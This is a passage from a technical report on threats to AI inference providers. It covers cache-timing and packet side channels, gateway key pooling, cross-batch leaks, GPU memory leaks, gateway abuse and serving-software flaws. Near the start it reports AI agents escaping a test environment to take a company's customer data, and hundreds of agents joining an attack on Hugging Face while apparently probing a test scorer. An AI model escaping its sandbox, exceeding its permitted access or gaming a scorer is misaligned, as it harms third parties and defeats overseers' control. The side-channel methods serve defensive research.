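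The notes list hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached them all. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* adds that Amazon couldn't verify the results the agents claimed on other companies' systems. The caution is justified. The security company CrowdStrike tracked an ARTEX campaign that targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine. A person also steered the agents at the important decisions. The FBI's own alert adds little evidence because it summarises 11 earlier reports and describes no new incidents.

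Agents can also break into systems that nobody told them to attack. While a researcher was running security benchmarks with the agent ARTEX, it escaped its test environment and took customer data from WorkOS, which makes developer tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for the evaluator METR, found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

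An agent doesn't need its own row in the table, because what it can reach still depends on the access it starts with. But a provider shouldn't assume that an intruder will weigh the likely profit against the effort, or that a small company is too obscure to be a target.

### Actual harm and theoretical power

The attacker classes that have done the most documented harm are mostly not the most powerful. The left-hand ranking below is based on evidence of harm to inference providers and their customers, and the right-hand one on what each class could do if it tried. The order of neighbouring classes is debatable in both rankings.

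| Rank | Evidence of actual harm | Theoretical power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key thief | State |
| 2 | Outside intruder | Operator or insider |
| 3 | Supply-chain attacker | Supply-chain attacker |
| 4 | Intermediary | Outside intruder |
| 5 | Operator or insider | Intermediary |
| 6 | Model copier | Key thief |
| 7 | State | Paying tenant |
| 8 | Paying tenant | Model copier |
| 9 | Network observer | Network observer |

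Key thieves come first on the left because several investigators have independently documented large bills. Intruders come second because Moore's canaries show thieves using what they stole. Intermediaries and operators have exposed prompts against customers' wishes, but nobody has traced a particular loss to those exposures. Model copying may have harmed developers a great deal, but it ranks sixth, mainly because that harm is so hard to measure.

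On the right, a state ranks first because it can compel several operators at once, and an operator ranks second because it can read and alter everything on its own machines. A supply-chain attacker can get similar access at many hosts if none of them notices the malicious software. States rank only seventh for harm, partly because public evidence connects them to few inference providers. That evidence is probably incomplete, because a state that obtained prompts by secret order or quiet intrusion would have no reason to run up a bill that someone might notice.

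## What can response timing reveal about other customers' prompts?

A paying tenant can use response times to check whether another customer sharing its cache recently sent a text that the tenant already has. Recovering an unknown text this way is much harder. The best result so far on a production service is the recovery of an eight-word test secret, with only four possible words at each position.

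### How a cached prefix shows up in the timing

A prefix match lets the engine skip part of prefill, which lowers TTFT. If an engine prefills 10,000 tokens a second, a 4,000-token match saves 0.4 seconds, which is easy to measure over the internet. A 16-token match saves 1.6 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network delay can hide.

Engines look for matches in blocks of tokens. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the usual scheme, in which the engine computes a hash (a short fingerprint) for each block of B tokens:

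h₀ = H(tokens 0 to B − 1)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens jB to (j + 1)B − 1)

Each hash includes the previous one, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. Nothing in either formula identifies the customer, so anyone who sends the same opening text hits the same blocks.

An attacker can't always detect the time saved. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) measured it on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Longer matches and larger models made it easier to detect, while faster GPUs made it harder. Under heavy load, queuing delays hid it almost completely, so an attacker would do best when traffic is light.

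Some APIs also report how many input tokens came from the cache, because cached tokens cost less. A tenant who can read that number can detect cache hits without timing responses.

Testing a guess also changes the cache, because the engine caches the guess when the tenant sends it. A second test will then be fast whether or not anybody else sent the same text, so the tenant can't reduce noise simply by repeating the measurement and taking an average. The tenant can wait for the entry to expire or push it out of memory with unrelated requests. In a local test by Song and colleagues, 15 requests of about 200 tokens each were enough to clear the cache. But clearing the cache also removes the victim's entry, so the victim has to send the prompt again before the tenant can repeat the test.

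Response timing can reveal whether another user has uploaded a particular document, and even that can be damaging. Song and colleagues built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial API and sent all its users' requests through one DeepSeek account, as such applications usually do. An attacker with 200 documents of interest then checked which of them another user had uploaded. The attack was 89 percent accurate, with a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The documents were 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, which made the time saving large. The attacker learns nothing new about a document's contents, but a law firm's opponents could learn that the firm is studying a particular company's merger filings.

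### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether real providers shared caches between customers. From one account, acting as the victim, they sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. From a second account, acting as the attacker, they then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. For comparison, they also sent new random prompts from the attacker's account, which could not already have been cached.

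The team collected 250 response times of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If F(t) is the share of responses that arrive within t seconds, the test statistic is

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Without caching, the two sets of times come from the same distribution and D should be small. The researchers reported caching only when the probability of getting a D that large by chance was below one in 100 million, and they further corrected for running several tests. They tested a single account first, then separate users, then separate organisations, moving to the next stage only where they had already found caching. On some services, the effect appeared only after 25 victim requests, probably because those services spread traffic over several servers with separate caches.

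Tests in September and early October 2024 detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of those shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. Anthropic, the eighth provider, shared Claude 3 Haiku's cache only within a customer's organisation, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini. Both companies had documented this.

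The team detected no caching at Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI or Together AI. One author co-founded Together AI, which went through the same procedure as the rest. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek, for example, did have a cache, and its API reported the hits, but they weren't measurably faster than misses.

Gu and colleagues notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The list of seven, which dates from 2024, is therefore a poor guide to which providers are vulnerable now.

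The audit is good evidence that a tenant can detect long matches over the public internet. Accuracy fell for prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens and approached chance for the shortest. The researchers also tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time, but couldn't reliably tell whether one extra token was in the cache.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

Token-by-token recovery would greatly reduce the number of tests an attacker needs. If a secret has n tokens with c candidates for each, an attacker who can confirm each token separately needs at most n × c tests, while one who can only test complete guesses may need cⁿ. For eight tokens with four candidates each, that is at most 32 tests instead of up to 65,536. However, if the attacker accepts a wrong token, guesses for later tokens will also fail, because the cache matches only exact prefixes.

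Song and colleagues recovered parts of system prompts from a chatbot running on the SGLang engine on their own local network. They fine-tuned a small language model to propose the next token and used time to first token (TTFT) to check each proposal. With one measurement, they identified 88 percent of cache hits but mistook 10 percent of misses for hits. Taking ten measurements and requiring roughly a majority to indicate a hit raised the detection rate to 99 percent and cut the false positive rate to 0.3 percent.

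Their headline result is 89 percent accuracy in recovering tokens, at an average of 111 requests per token. That doesn't mean they recovered 89 percent of each prompt. Out of 200 target prompts, the 100 most successful attempts yielded fewer than 12 tokens each on average, and the longest recovery was 81 tokens after 10,260 requests. The attacker also had several advantages:

- The network was local, so delays were stable.
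- The fine-tuning data came from the same collection of synthetic prompts as the targets.
- The attacker could make the chatbot send its system prompt again whenever a fresh copy was needed in the cache.

The last advantage applies to real chatbots, which send their instructions with every message, but it doesn't help against another user's one-off question. Gu and colleagues thought such attacks were unlikely to be a practical threat at the time.

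*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that used the order in which answers came back, so it didn't need to measure small time differences. SGLang had a scheduling policy that served the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first. PromptPeek surrounded its guesses with filler requests, so that a correct guess was served before the wrong ones.

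The paper counts partial recovery as success and reports rates of 99 percent for recovering the user's input to a known template, 98 percent for recovering the template, and 95 percent with no prior knowledge. With no prior knowledge, PromptPeek recovered 1,075 of 1,333 prompts in full, or about 81 percent, but only 56 of the 180 from a commercial prompt marketplace. The marketplace prompts had odd formatting, emojis and typos, which the attacker's model predicted poorly.

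Form-like prompts are the most worrying case. An attacker needed 60 guesses to recover the gender, age, weight and height entered in a health template. Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but rare ones could take thousands. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093. These counts exclude filler requests, and every round needed more than 32 of those.

PromptPeek depends on that scheduling policy, a known tokenizer and the victim's cache entry being on the server that handles the attacker's requests. The experiments used one A100 GPU, and recovery got worse once traffic from other users passed about one request a second. The reported percentages therefore apply to a small, quiet server. Large providers have many servers and far more traffic, and Wu and colleagues left tests on public clouds for later work.

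Some applications add a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so an attacker can easily tell them apart. Song and colleagues tried to learn whether a named person had asked about a particular medical condition. With five probes, they detected 95 percent of the true cases, but they also got a false alarm in 15 percent of cases where the same person had asked about a different condition, so an attacker could easily infer the wrong condition.

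### Gateways that merge their customers

A provider that properly isolates organisations can still leak information between customers if a gateway presents thousands of them as one organisation. Aggregators often do this because they pay for everyone's requests through their own API keys.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter. Separate accounts didn't share a cache when calling the providers directly, which is reassuring about Fireworks, one of the seven from 2024. Through OpenRouter's default credentials, all three providers showed sharing between accounts. At Groq, every response that reported a cached-token count showed a match, although response times alone weren't conclusive. Response times did reveal the sharing at Fireworks. At OpenAI, only 4.8 percent of requests hit the cache. The sharing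 disappeared when each OpenRouter customer supplied its own provider key.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, looked for the exact point where customers' identities get lost. In their test, customer A sends a long random prompt, customer B sends the same one, A repeats it, and B sends something unrelated. A leak produces cached-token counts of 0, h, h, 0, where h is the length of the match. The third request confirms that the prompt was in the cache, and the fourth confirms that B doesn't get hits on everything.

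None of the five open-source gateways tested (NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API) tied a customer to a particular provider key by default. When two customers shared a key, all five leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic (for OpenAI the pattern was 0, 1408, 1408, 0 every time). Buying more keys doesn't fix this by itself, because three of the gateways chose a key separately for each request, so one customer's prompts gradually reached the caches of every key.

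The researchers selected 28 closed chat models from OpenRouter's most-used list for the last week of July 2026. They found sharing between accounts on 12, which carried about a third of the 28 models' token volume and 7 percent of the whole platform's. One model showed no sharing on the tested route, 11 gave inconclusive results and four went untested. Fahey had reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't respond to the invitation that followed.

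A large gateway can't easily give every customer a separate identity, so some customers may have to share one. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, and OpenAI creates extra organisations only on request.

Sun and colleagues also recovered the eight-word secret. A victim account that they controlled sent about 960 known words followed by the secret. The attacker tried four words at each position, and the right one produced a cached-token count exactly one higher than the others. To rule out hits caused by its own earlier guesses, the attacker compared every reading with one from a second conversation that it had written itself. The researchers then repeated the entire run without the victim, and the difference disappeared. Recovering and verifying the 16 bits, roughly the information in a five-digit number, took 258 requests.

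Scaling this up looks difficult. Recovering eight words from a 2,048-word list this way would take 98,370 requests, and the victim's entry would have to stay in the cache throughout. Two runs with eight candidates per position had to stop because one response missed the cache. The precision of cached-token counts also varies by route. Of 11 versions of the Grok model on one gateway, only one consistently reported counts to the nearest token, and two rounded to blocks of 128. Sun and colleagues found no stable production route for recovering arbitrary text. For most customers, the realistic risk is still that someone who already suspects what their prompt says could confirm it.

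### What the defences cost

Gu and colleagues recommended a separate cache for each user. They expected this to keep most of the savings from caching, because different people's prompts rarely start with the same long text. That is plausible for people typing questions, but users of the same coding agent all send the same instructions and tool descriptions before their own text. Sun and colleagues counted between 1,559 and 8,794 reusable tokens in 17 published examples from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode. When they modelled agent traffic, complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as full sharing. A company whose chatbot sends one long system prompt loses much less, because its own requests can still share a cache.

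A cache salt is a value that the engine mixes into the first block's hash. Each hash depends on the one before, so a different salt changes all of them, and customers with different salts never share cached blocks. vLLM added an optional `cache_salt` field after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, the vulnerability record for this timing leak. Giving each customer a different salt loses the same savings as giving each a separate cache. The gateway should use a secret key to derive the salt from the customer's authenticated identity, because if customers choose their own salts, an attacker can copy the victim's.

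Sun and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, which is to share the public instructions and start the customer-specific part just before the first private token. In their model, this cost only 1.7 to 2.5 percent more than full sharing. The operator has to label the public text correctly, and the boundary has to line up with the blocks in which the provider reports cache use.

SafeKV, from *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025), checks each request with rules and a language model, and isolates only the prompts it identifies as sensitive. Pennas and colleagues object that these checks slow the server down and that a sensitive prompt stays exposed if it is misclassified.

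CacheSolidarity records which user created each cache entry, without analyzing what the prompts mean. Suppose user 1 sends a customer-support template containing the name John Doe, and user 2 sends the same template with another name. User 2 reuses the cached template, and the system flags the last entry the two prompts share. If user 3 then tries out names in the template, reuse stops at the flagged entry, so even a correct guess gets a slow response. User 1 can still reuse the whole cached prompt.

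Compared with per-user isolation, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70 percent more cache reuse and up to 30 percent lower latency. It can't protect a secret in the first cache entry, a gap that affected 0.01 to 1.35 percent of prompts in four collections. It also can't stop an attacker who guesses correctly before any other user has triggered a flag, which affected 1.5 to 5 percent of prompts in the same collections. The second range depends on how well the attacker guesses, and the test used BERT, a fairly old and small model, so a modern one would probably guess better.

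CacheSolidarity also switches its isolation off when heavy load hides the timing difference, which is reasonable if timing is the only signal. A provider that reports cached token counts to customers should leave the isolation on, because those counts still reveal cache hits under heavy load.

| Defence | Measured cost or effect | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cache or salt per customer | 2.29 to 3.14 times the cost of full sharing, for modelled agent traffic | Prompts of users whom a gateway merges into one customer |
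| Shared public instructions, private remainder | 1.7 to 2.5 percent above full sharing, in the same model | Private text that the operator labels as public |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70 percent more reuse and 30 percent lower latency than per-user isolation | The first cache entry, and correct first guesses |
| Sharing only in units of at least four tokens | In Song and colleagues' test, token recovery fell from 91.5 to 49 percent | About half the tokens, for roughly twice the requests |

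The figures come from different workloads, so they don't give an exact ranking. Gu and colleagues also mention delaying cache hits so they take as long as misses. The provider still saves GPU time, but customers lose the faster response. The delay hides little if the bill shows a discount for cached tokens.

### Current isolation policies

By 2026, the major providers had all documented some boundary around their caches. The table is based on Pennas and colleagues and on the provider documentation that Sun and colleagues collected in August.

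| Service | Requests can share a cache within |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | One organisation |
| Anthropic's own API | One workspace |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | One organisation |
| Azure OpenAI | One subscription |
| Google's Gemini API and Vertex AI | One project |
| vLLM with default settings | The whole server |

A host that runs vLLM for many customers therefore has to add the isolation itself. Prompts could also be exposed within a company. If the human resources department and a contractor use the same OpenAI organisation, the contractor could in principle use response timing to test for the department's prompts.

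Documented policies are good evidence of how providers separate caches, but they aren't proof. Sun and colleagues tested three unnamed providers directly, and two kept caches separate as expected. At the third, two teams that used the same conversation identifier seemed to share cached tokens, though the experiment didn't establish whether the identifier was the cause.

### What an observer of encrypted traffic can learn

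A network observer needs only the sizes and times of the encrypted packets, not an account or a shared cache. When a service streams an answer a few tokens at a time, longer words make slightly larger packets, and the answer produces a pattern of packet sizes and the time gaps between them.

Gu and colleagues describe earlier attacks on this pattern. Weiss and colleagues (2024) inferred token lengths from packet sizes and partly reconstructed the encrypted answers. Other researchers used the delays between packets, which reveal how predictable the text is when the engine uses speculative decoding. In speculative decoding, the engine drafts several tokens with little compute and then checks them together, so predictable passages arrive in bursts and surprising ones arrive slowly.

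Microsoft's Whisper Leak, published in November 2025, uses a trained classifier to recognise only one chosen topic. Its high accuracy in tests doesn't show how useful it would be in practice, because a real observer would have to pick out a few conversations among many. If one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic and the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real case. When Microsoft simulated the one-in-10,000 ratio, it could make the classifier strict enough for many of the models to avoid all false alarms and still catch between 5 and 50 percent of the target conversations.

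Isolating caches does not protect against this observer, so providers have to change the stream. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure added a field of random text of varying length to each streamed piece of an answer, so that packet size no longer tracks word length. Mistral and xAI also deployed protections. Padding uses extra bandwidth and leaves the timing of packets visible. Sending tokens in larger groups hides more of the timing but makes the answer appear less smoothly. A customer whose provider does neither can turn streaming off and wait for the complete answer. The observer then sees little more than the answer's total length and how long it took.

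## How else can customers who share a platform affect one another?

Customers also share database connections, request queues, GPU memory, batches and the gateway's records of failures. A flaw in any of these can let one customer read another's data, change an answer or interrupt the service. One such flaw, a 2023 bug at OpenAI, affected real users. Researchers found the others, some on live platforms and some on their own machines.

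| Shared part | What can go wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Database connections | A user receives somebody else's data | Happened in production |
| Queues and storage on platforms that run customers' code | A customer reads or changes others' requests and models | Researchers broke into live platforms, with no known victims |
| GPU scratch memory | One program reads what another left behind | Laboratory |
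| The batch | One request changes another's answer, or reveals its text | Laboratory; only argued for production services |
| The engine's main loop | One request slows down all the others | Laboratory |
| The gateway's failure records | One customer's errors cut off another's route | Laboratory |

### Data sent to the wrong user

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces this to redis-py, an open-source library that ChatGPT's server used to fetch cached user data. The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection received it. This usually caused an error, but if the reply matched the data type the next request expected, one user's information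 appeared in another user's account.

The leak became serious when a change to the server caused a spike in cancelled requests. Over nine hours, the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2 percent of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers, including names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believes very few subscribers' details reached another person, because that person had to open a particular email or account page.

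Nobody had attacked the system, and the language model was not involved. A provider that handles prompts through pooled connections could make the same mistake with them. Besides fixing the library, OpenAI added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check can also catch mix-ups with other causes.

### Customers who bring their own code

Some platforms let customers upload models that contain code. In 2024, Wiz researchers tested the risk at Hugging Face by uploading a model in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens the file. Hugging Face scanned for dangerous pickle files but still ran them, because many legitimate models use the format. From inside the model's container, the researchers could take on the identity of the machine running it and obtain secrets from the shared cluster, which could have given them access to other customers'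 models. In a separate service for hosting applications, they could overwrite other customers' stored application images.

Replicate had confined its model containers better. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* reports that the model the researchers uploaded couldn't easily escape its container to the host machine, but it shared a network with a trusted helper program. That program had an open, unencrypted connection to a queue holding many customers' requests. The researchers inserted their own commands into the connection, received a request's prompt and answer, and showed that they could change the answer.

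According to Replicate's own account, *Shared network vulnerability disclosure* (nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke, 2024), the company knew it should encrypt this traffic but thought that network isolation gave it more time. It had missed that the model and the helper shared a network. Replicate blocked the attack on 2 February 2024, less than a day after Wiz advised it to remove the containers' raw network access, and had encrypted the traffic by 20 February. It found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

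### Leftover data in GPU memory

A program running on a GPU uses a small, fast area called local memory for intermediate results. If the GPU doesn't clear this area, the next program can read what is left there. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) found this flaw in GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it in some from Imagination. NVIDIA said its GPUs weren't affected.

On one AMD graphics card, each GPU operation leaked about 5.5 megabytes, or about 181 megabytes for a single query to a model with seven billion parameters. From this data, the researchers captured the short list of numbers, about 4 kilobytes, that the model multiplies by a large matrix of weights just before it produces a token. They took the matrix from the public copy of the model and did the multiplication themselves, which let them follow another user's conversation with only a few wrong, missing or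 repeated words. To keep the demonstration simple, they had replaced the engine's multiplication code with a version that put the whole list in local memory.

The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU while the victim is using it, which a customer of an ordinary inference API can't do. Trail of Bits thought large clouds were unlikely to share GPUs in a vulnerable way, but couldn't confirm it. The leak did cross the boundary between containers on multi-user servers.

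AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes an optional mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between programs. The company began releasing fixes in May 2024 and was still updating its list in July 2025. The mode is off by default and slows down GPUs that would otherwise run several programs at once, so a host that rents out shares of AMD GPUs has to check that it is on. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* covers another, similar leak. AMD doesn't believe this leak affects products using ROCm, its software for GPU computing.

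### Requests in the same batch

In most models, requests in a batch share hardware but don't affect one another's answers. However, some ways of making models cheaper to run allow one request to affect the answer to another.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert accepts from a batch:

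capacity = k·s·N / n

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts, k is how many experts each token uses, and s is the slack allowed for uneven demand. When an expert is full, it ignores further tokens, so an attacker who fills it can degrade somebody else's answer.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, tried this on Mixtral, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer. Standard Mixtral isn't vulnerable because it doesn't limit how many tokens each expert accepts, so the researchers added a limit. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each, so with k = 2 and s = 1.6, each expert accepted at most 38 of the 96 tokens. The attacker controlled seven of the prompts and put the victim's last. After a random search for suitable tokens, the model's most likely answer to 1+1 changed from 2 to 1. This was an easy target,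 because the model originally gave "2" a probability of only about 26 percent and "1" about 20 percent. The attack failed once each expert could accept half the batch, and shuffling the order of the batch also stopped it.

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used a similar effect to recover a victim's text. In the modified Mixtral it tested, each expert took the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch and broke ties by their order in the batch. If the attacker guessed the victim's next token correctly, the guess and the real token tied for an expert's last slot, and swapping their order changed the attacker's output. The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, letter by letter, with about 100 queries per letter.

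However, the attacker had a copy of the model, controlled where each prompt went in the batch, and could have the victim's prompt processed repeatedly. The model had only two layers, and the researchers rounded some of its numbers to create ties. For each guess, the attacker might have to consider every combination of experts that a token could have used. Two layers of eight experts give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations, but 32 layers would give 2²⁵⁶, which is far too many to try. Yona and colleagues say the attack is currently infeasible against real systems. They suggest an attacker might influence the batch through timing, but didn't test this.

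*Quantamination* (2026) describes an attack that needs less control. Many engines save memory and time by rounding a model's intermediate numbers. If the engine sets the rounding scale from the largest and smallest numbers in the batch, a victim's prompt slightly changes how the engine rounds the attacker's numbers. The attack recovered 99.6 to 100 percent of the victim's tokens when the attacker shared a batch with the victim and could see the probability of the model's top choice. Sharing a batch with a particular victim is still hard on a busy service with many servers. An operator can remove the leak by fixing the scale in advance or calculating it separately for each request.

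Someone could also deliberately build a leak into a model. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes changes to a model's structure that copy data between requests in a batch, or let one user control another's answers. A host that loads unusual model code for shared use should check that changing one request doesn't affect the results of others in the same batch.

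### Slowing everyone down

A tenant can harm others without learning anything about them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) found a valid request that increased other users' wait for a first token from milliseconds to seconds on a vLLM server. The server stayed up but did almost no useful work for those users. The request added CPU work to every decode step, and the operating system kept pausing the part of vLLM that drives the engine. All requests depended on that part, so each pause delayed everyone, even though the GPU wasn't the bottleneck.

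Fair queuing would weaken the memory-crowding attack in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. Under first-come-first-served scheduling, a customer who submits 90 requests makes the next customer wait behind all 90. If the scheduler instead takes one request from each customer in turn, the next customer waits behind only one of them. A fairer scheduler counts tokens instead of requests, since one long prompt can take as much work as many short ones.

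The operator would have to time each decode step to find the request that slowed vLLM, then remove it. Counting tokens wouldn't be enough, because that request slowed the other users far more than expected from its length.

### When one customer's errors close another's route

Customers who share a gateway can interfere with one another when requests fail, even if each has a separate quota. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in LiteLLM. When a deployment (one copy of a model that the gateway can use) returns certain errors, LiteLLM stops sending it requests for a short time, five seconds by default. This cooldown applies to all customers, which is sensible if the server has crashed. But if one customer has sent too many requests, the others also lose access to a deployment that may soon work again.

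The researchers found two ways to exploit this. In one, an attacker sends requests that exceed its own limit and name a deployment that another customer uses. LiteLLM rejects the requests without contacting the deployment, but still records a failure against it. Two rejected requests were enough to move another customer's traffic from both of its main deployments to a fallback.

An attacker can also use up a deployment's shared capacity while staying within its own quota. In one test, each customer could send 15 requests a minute, but the two main deployments together could accept only 12. The cooldown can outlast the shortage. With a 15-second cooldown, the victim was still locked out three, six and nine seconds after the attacker stopped, although requests sent directly to the model succeeded. Repeated short bursts kept the victim out for much longer. In one 90-second run without quotas,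 the attacker was active about 1.5 percent of the time, and 148 of the victim's 219 test requests failed.

A fallback can also do harm by sending requests outside a customer's permitted region. This happened to all 20 test requests when the cooldown removed every deployment in the victim's region. With fallback turned off, all 20 failed. In another test, five voters answered multiple-choice questions. Four asked a model through the gateway, and the fifth, the attacker, always voted for option A. By cutting off the other four, the attacker changed the result to A on all eight questions where another option had been winning.

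Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. One marks rejections at a customer's own limit so that they can't count against a deployment. The other applies a cooldown for excess requests only to the customer who triggered it, while cooldowns for server faults still apply to everyone. In five paired runs, the second fix reduced the number of the victim's requests sent to fallback after recovery, from 54 of 60 to none.

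It also means each customer has to discover a shared limit separately. With 64 customers, the median number of requests reaching the overloaded service rose from 15 to 209. A shorter cooldown for everyone would let the victim back in sooner, but also the attacker.

These tests used the researchers' own servers, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The researchers had not yet contacted LiteLLM's maintainers when the paper was written. Kong, another gateway, had a related problem when it shared records of server health between users, but only with an optional setting enabled. Regular health checks restored service after about nine seconds.

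### Tracking whose data is whose

Shi and colleagues built GIFT to keep users' data apart even if an attacker takes over the serving software. It moves enforcement of this separation into a small separate program called the monitor. The customer's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with the customer's key. The serving software can schedule and batch these encrypted tokens without reading them. The monitor decrypts them just before the GPU needs them and encrypts the results before returning them.

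The monitor also records which customer owns each region of GPU memory. Before the GPU runs an operation, the monitor looks up a rule describing how data moves through that operation. For example, adding a fixed set of model weights to each row leaves every row with its original owner. If an operation would mix two customers' data, the monitor blocks it. Checking each instruction as it ran would make the GPU several times slower, so the researchers worked out the rules in advance for 29 families of operations. The monitor applies them on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier operations.

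The basic version reduced throughput by at most 4.1 percent in the main tests. The version that uses confidential computing reduced it by up to 6.7 percent, or 10.7 percent with speculative decoding. Each new kind of GPU operation needs some manual analysis, which could be a burden when an engine changes every week.

Requiring each piece of private data to have one owner should also prevent the use of a rounding scale calculated from several customers' numbers. It seems to rule out sharing cached prefixes between customers too, unless the system treats some text as public. The measured overhead doesn't include the savings lost by not sharing prefixes.

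### How much separation to buy

Providers can separate customers at several levels. Each level in the table usually leaves less for them to share.

| Level | What keeps customers apart | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers in software | Code that checks who owns each request and cache entry | The engine, its memory and the GPU |
| Separate processes or containers | The operating system | The operating system itself, and often the GPU and local network |
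| Virtual machines | A hypervisor | The physical machine, sometimes including its GPU |
| Dedicated GPUs | Separate hardware for running the model | The gateway, internal network and administrative systems |
| Dedicated clusters | Separate servers and internal network | The provider's staff, software updates and control plane |

Isolation at one level doesn't always provide isolation at the others. A customer with a dedicated GPU may still run in a container on a shared machine, and Attacking Cloud Service Providers notes that NVIDIA's software for giving containers access to GPUs has had flaws that let code escape the container. A dedicated GPU keeps other customers' requests out of the batch, but it wouldn't have prevented OpenAI's 2023 bug, which was in the software that looks up users' information.

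Dedicated hardware is expensive mainly because one customer leaves it idle more often. The cost is

cost per token = hourly price / (tokens per hour at full load × share of time busy)

Suppose a GPU costs $3 an hour and produces 1,000 tokens a second when busy, or 3.6 million an hour. If many customers keep it busy 80 percent of the time, it produces 2.88 million tokens an hour, at $1.04 per million. If one customer keeps it busy only 20 percent of the time, it produces 0.72 million an hour, and each million costs $4.17, four times as much.

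This assumes that the dedicated GPU works just as efficiently when it is busy. A single customer often can't fill a large batch, so the difference may be greater. But a customer with enough steady traffic to keep a GPU busy 80 percent of the time pays little or nothing extra for sole use of it. GIFT's worst measured loss of throughput, 10.7 percent, would raise the cost per token by about 12 percent. For a customer with light traffic who mainly fears compromised serving software, GIFT would be much cheaper than renting a mostly idle GPU.

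## How do intruders get into the serving software?

Intruders mostly get into serving software in two ways. Some send requests to a part of the engine that its developers meant only for administrators or for other parts of the engine, as an attacker did to the host NEAR AI in November 2026. Others put malicious code into a package that providers install, so they don't have to attack a provider's server directly. Attackers did this to users of the LiteLLM gateway in March and again in October.

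Inference engines are prone to the first problem because many began as research code for a private cluster, where everyone on the network was a colleague. A large model also needs several processes, often on several machines, that must exchange data constantly and quickly. Much of that design remains in the engines companies now use to serve the public.

### Data that runs as code

To send an object to another process, a program turns it into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from them, a step called deserialisation. Python's pickle format, which Wiz's researchers used against Hugging Face, is dangerous because the bytes can specify functions for the receiver to run during this step. Developers still like pickle because it can handle almost any Python object.

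On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published six flaws in SGLang. One was in a route for loading adapters (a route is a server address that triggers a particular function). SGLang checked the incoming data against a list of forbidden functions, but the list was incomplete. Attackers can usually get around such lists before long, because Python has so many ways to run a command.

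Another of the six flaws was in a route that loads new weights from a Hugging Face repository. SGLang fell back on an unsafe loader for older weight files that use pickle, so its support for safer formats didn't protect it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-15976* rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity and lists every version up to 0.5.15 as affected.

A model with safe weight files can still carry code elsewhere in the download. CERT/CC describes a separate SGLang flaw that let a malicious model run code through its chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into a prompt. A host that lets customers choose any public model has to treat the whole download as untrusted.

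SGLang's maintainers hadn't patched the six flaws when CERT/CC published them, and attempts to coordinate with the maintainers had failed. Action1's *CVE-2026-15974* now lists an update that resolves the flaws, and Halo Security links to a patch for the chat-template flaw. The maintainers had also begun replacing pickle with msgpack, a format that carries only data, but in July SGLang still used pickle by default for messages between its processes. An operator should therefore check that setting as well as the version number.

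### Administrative routes without a password

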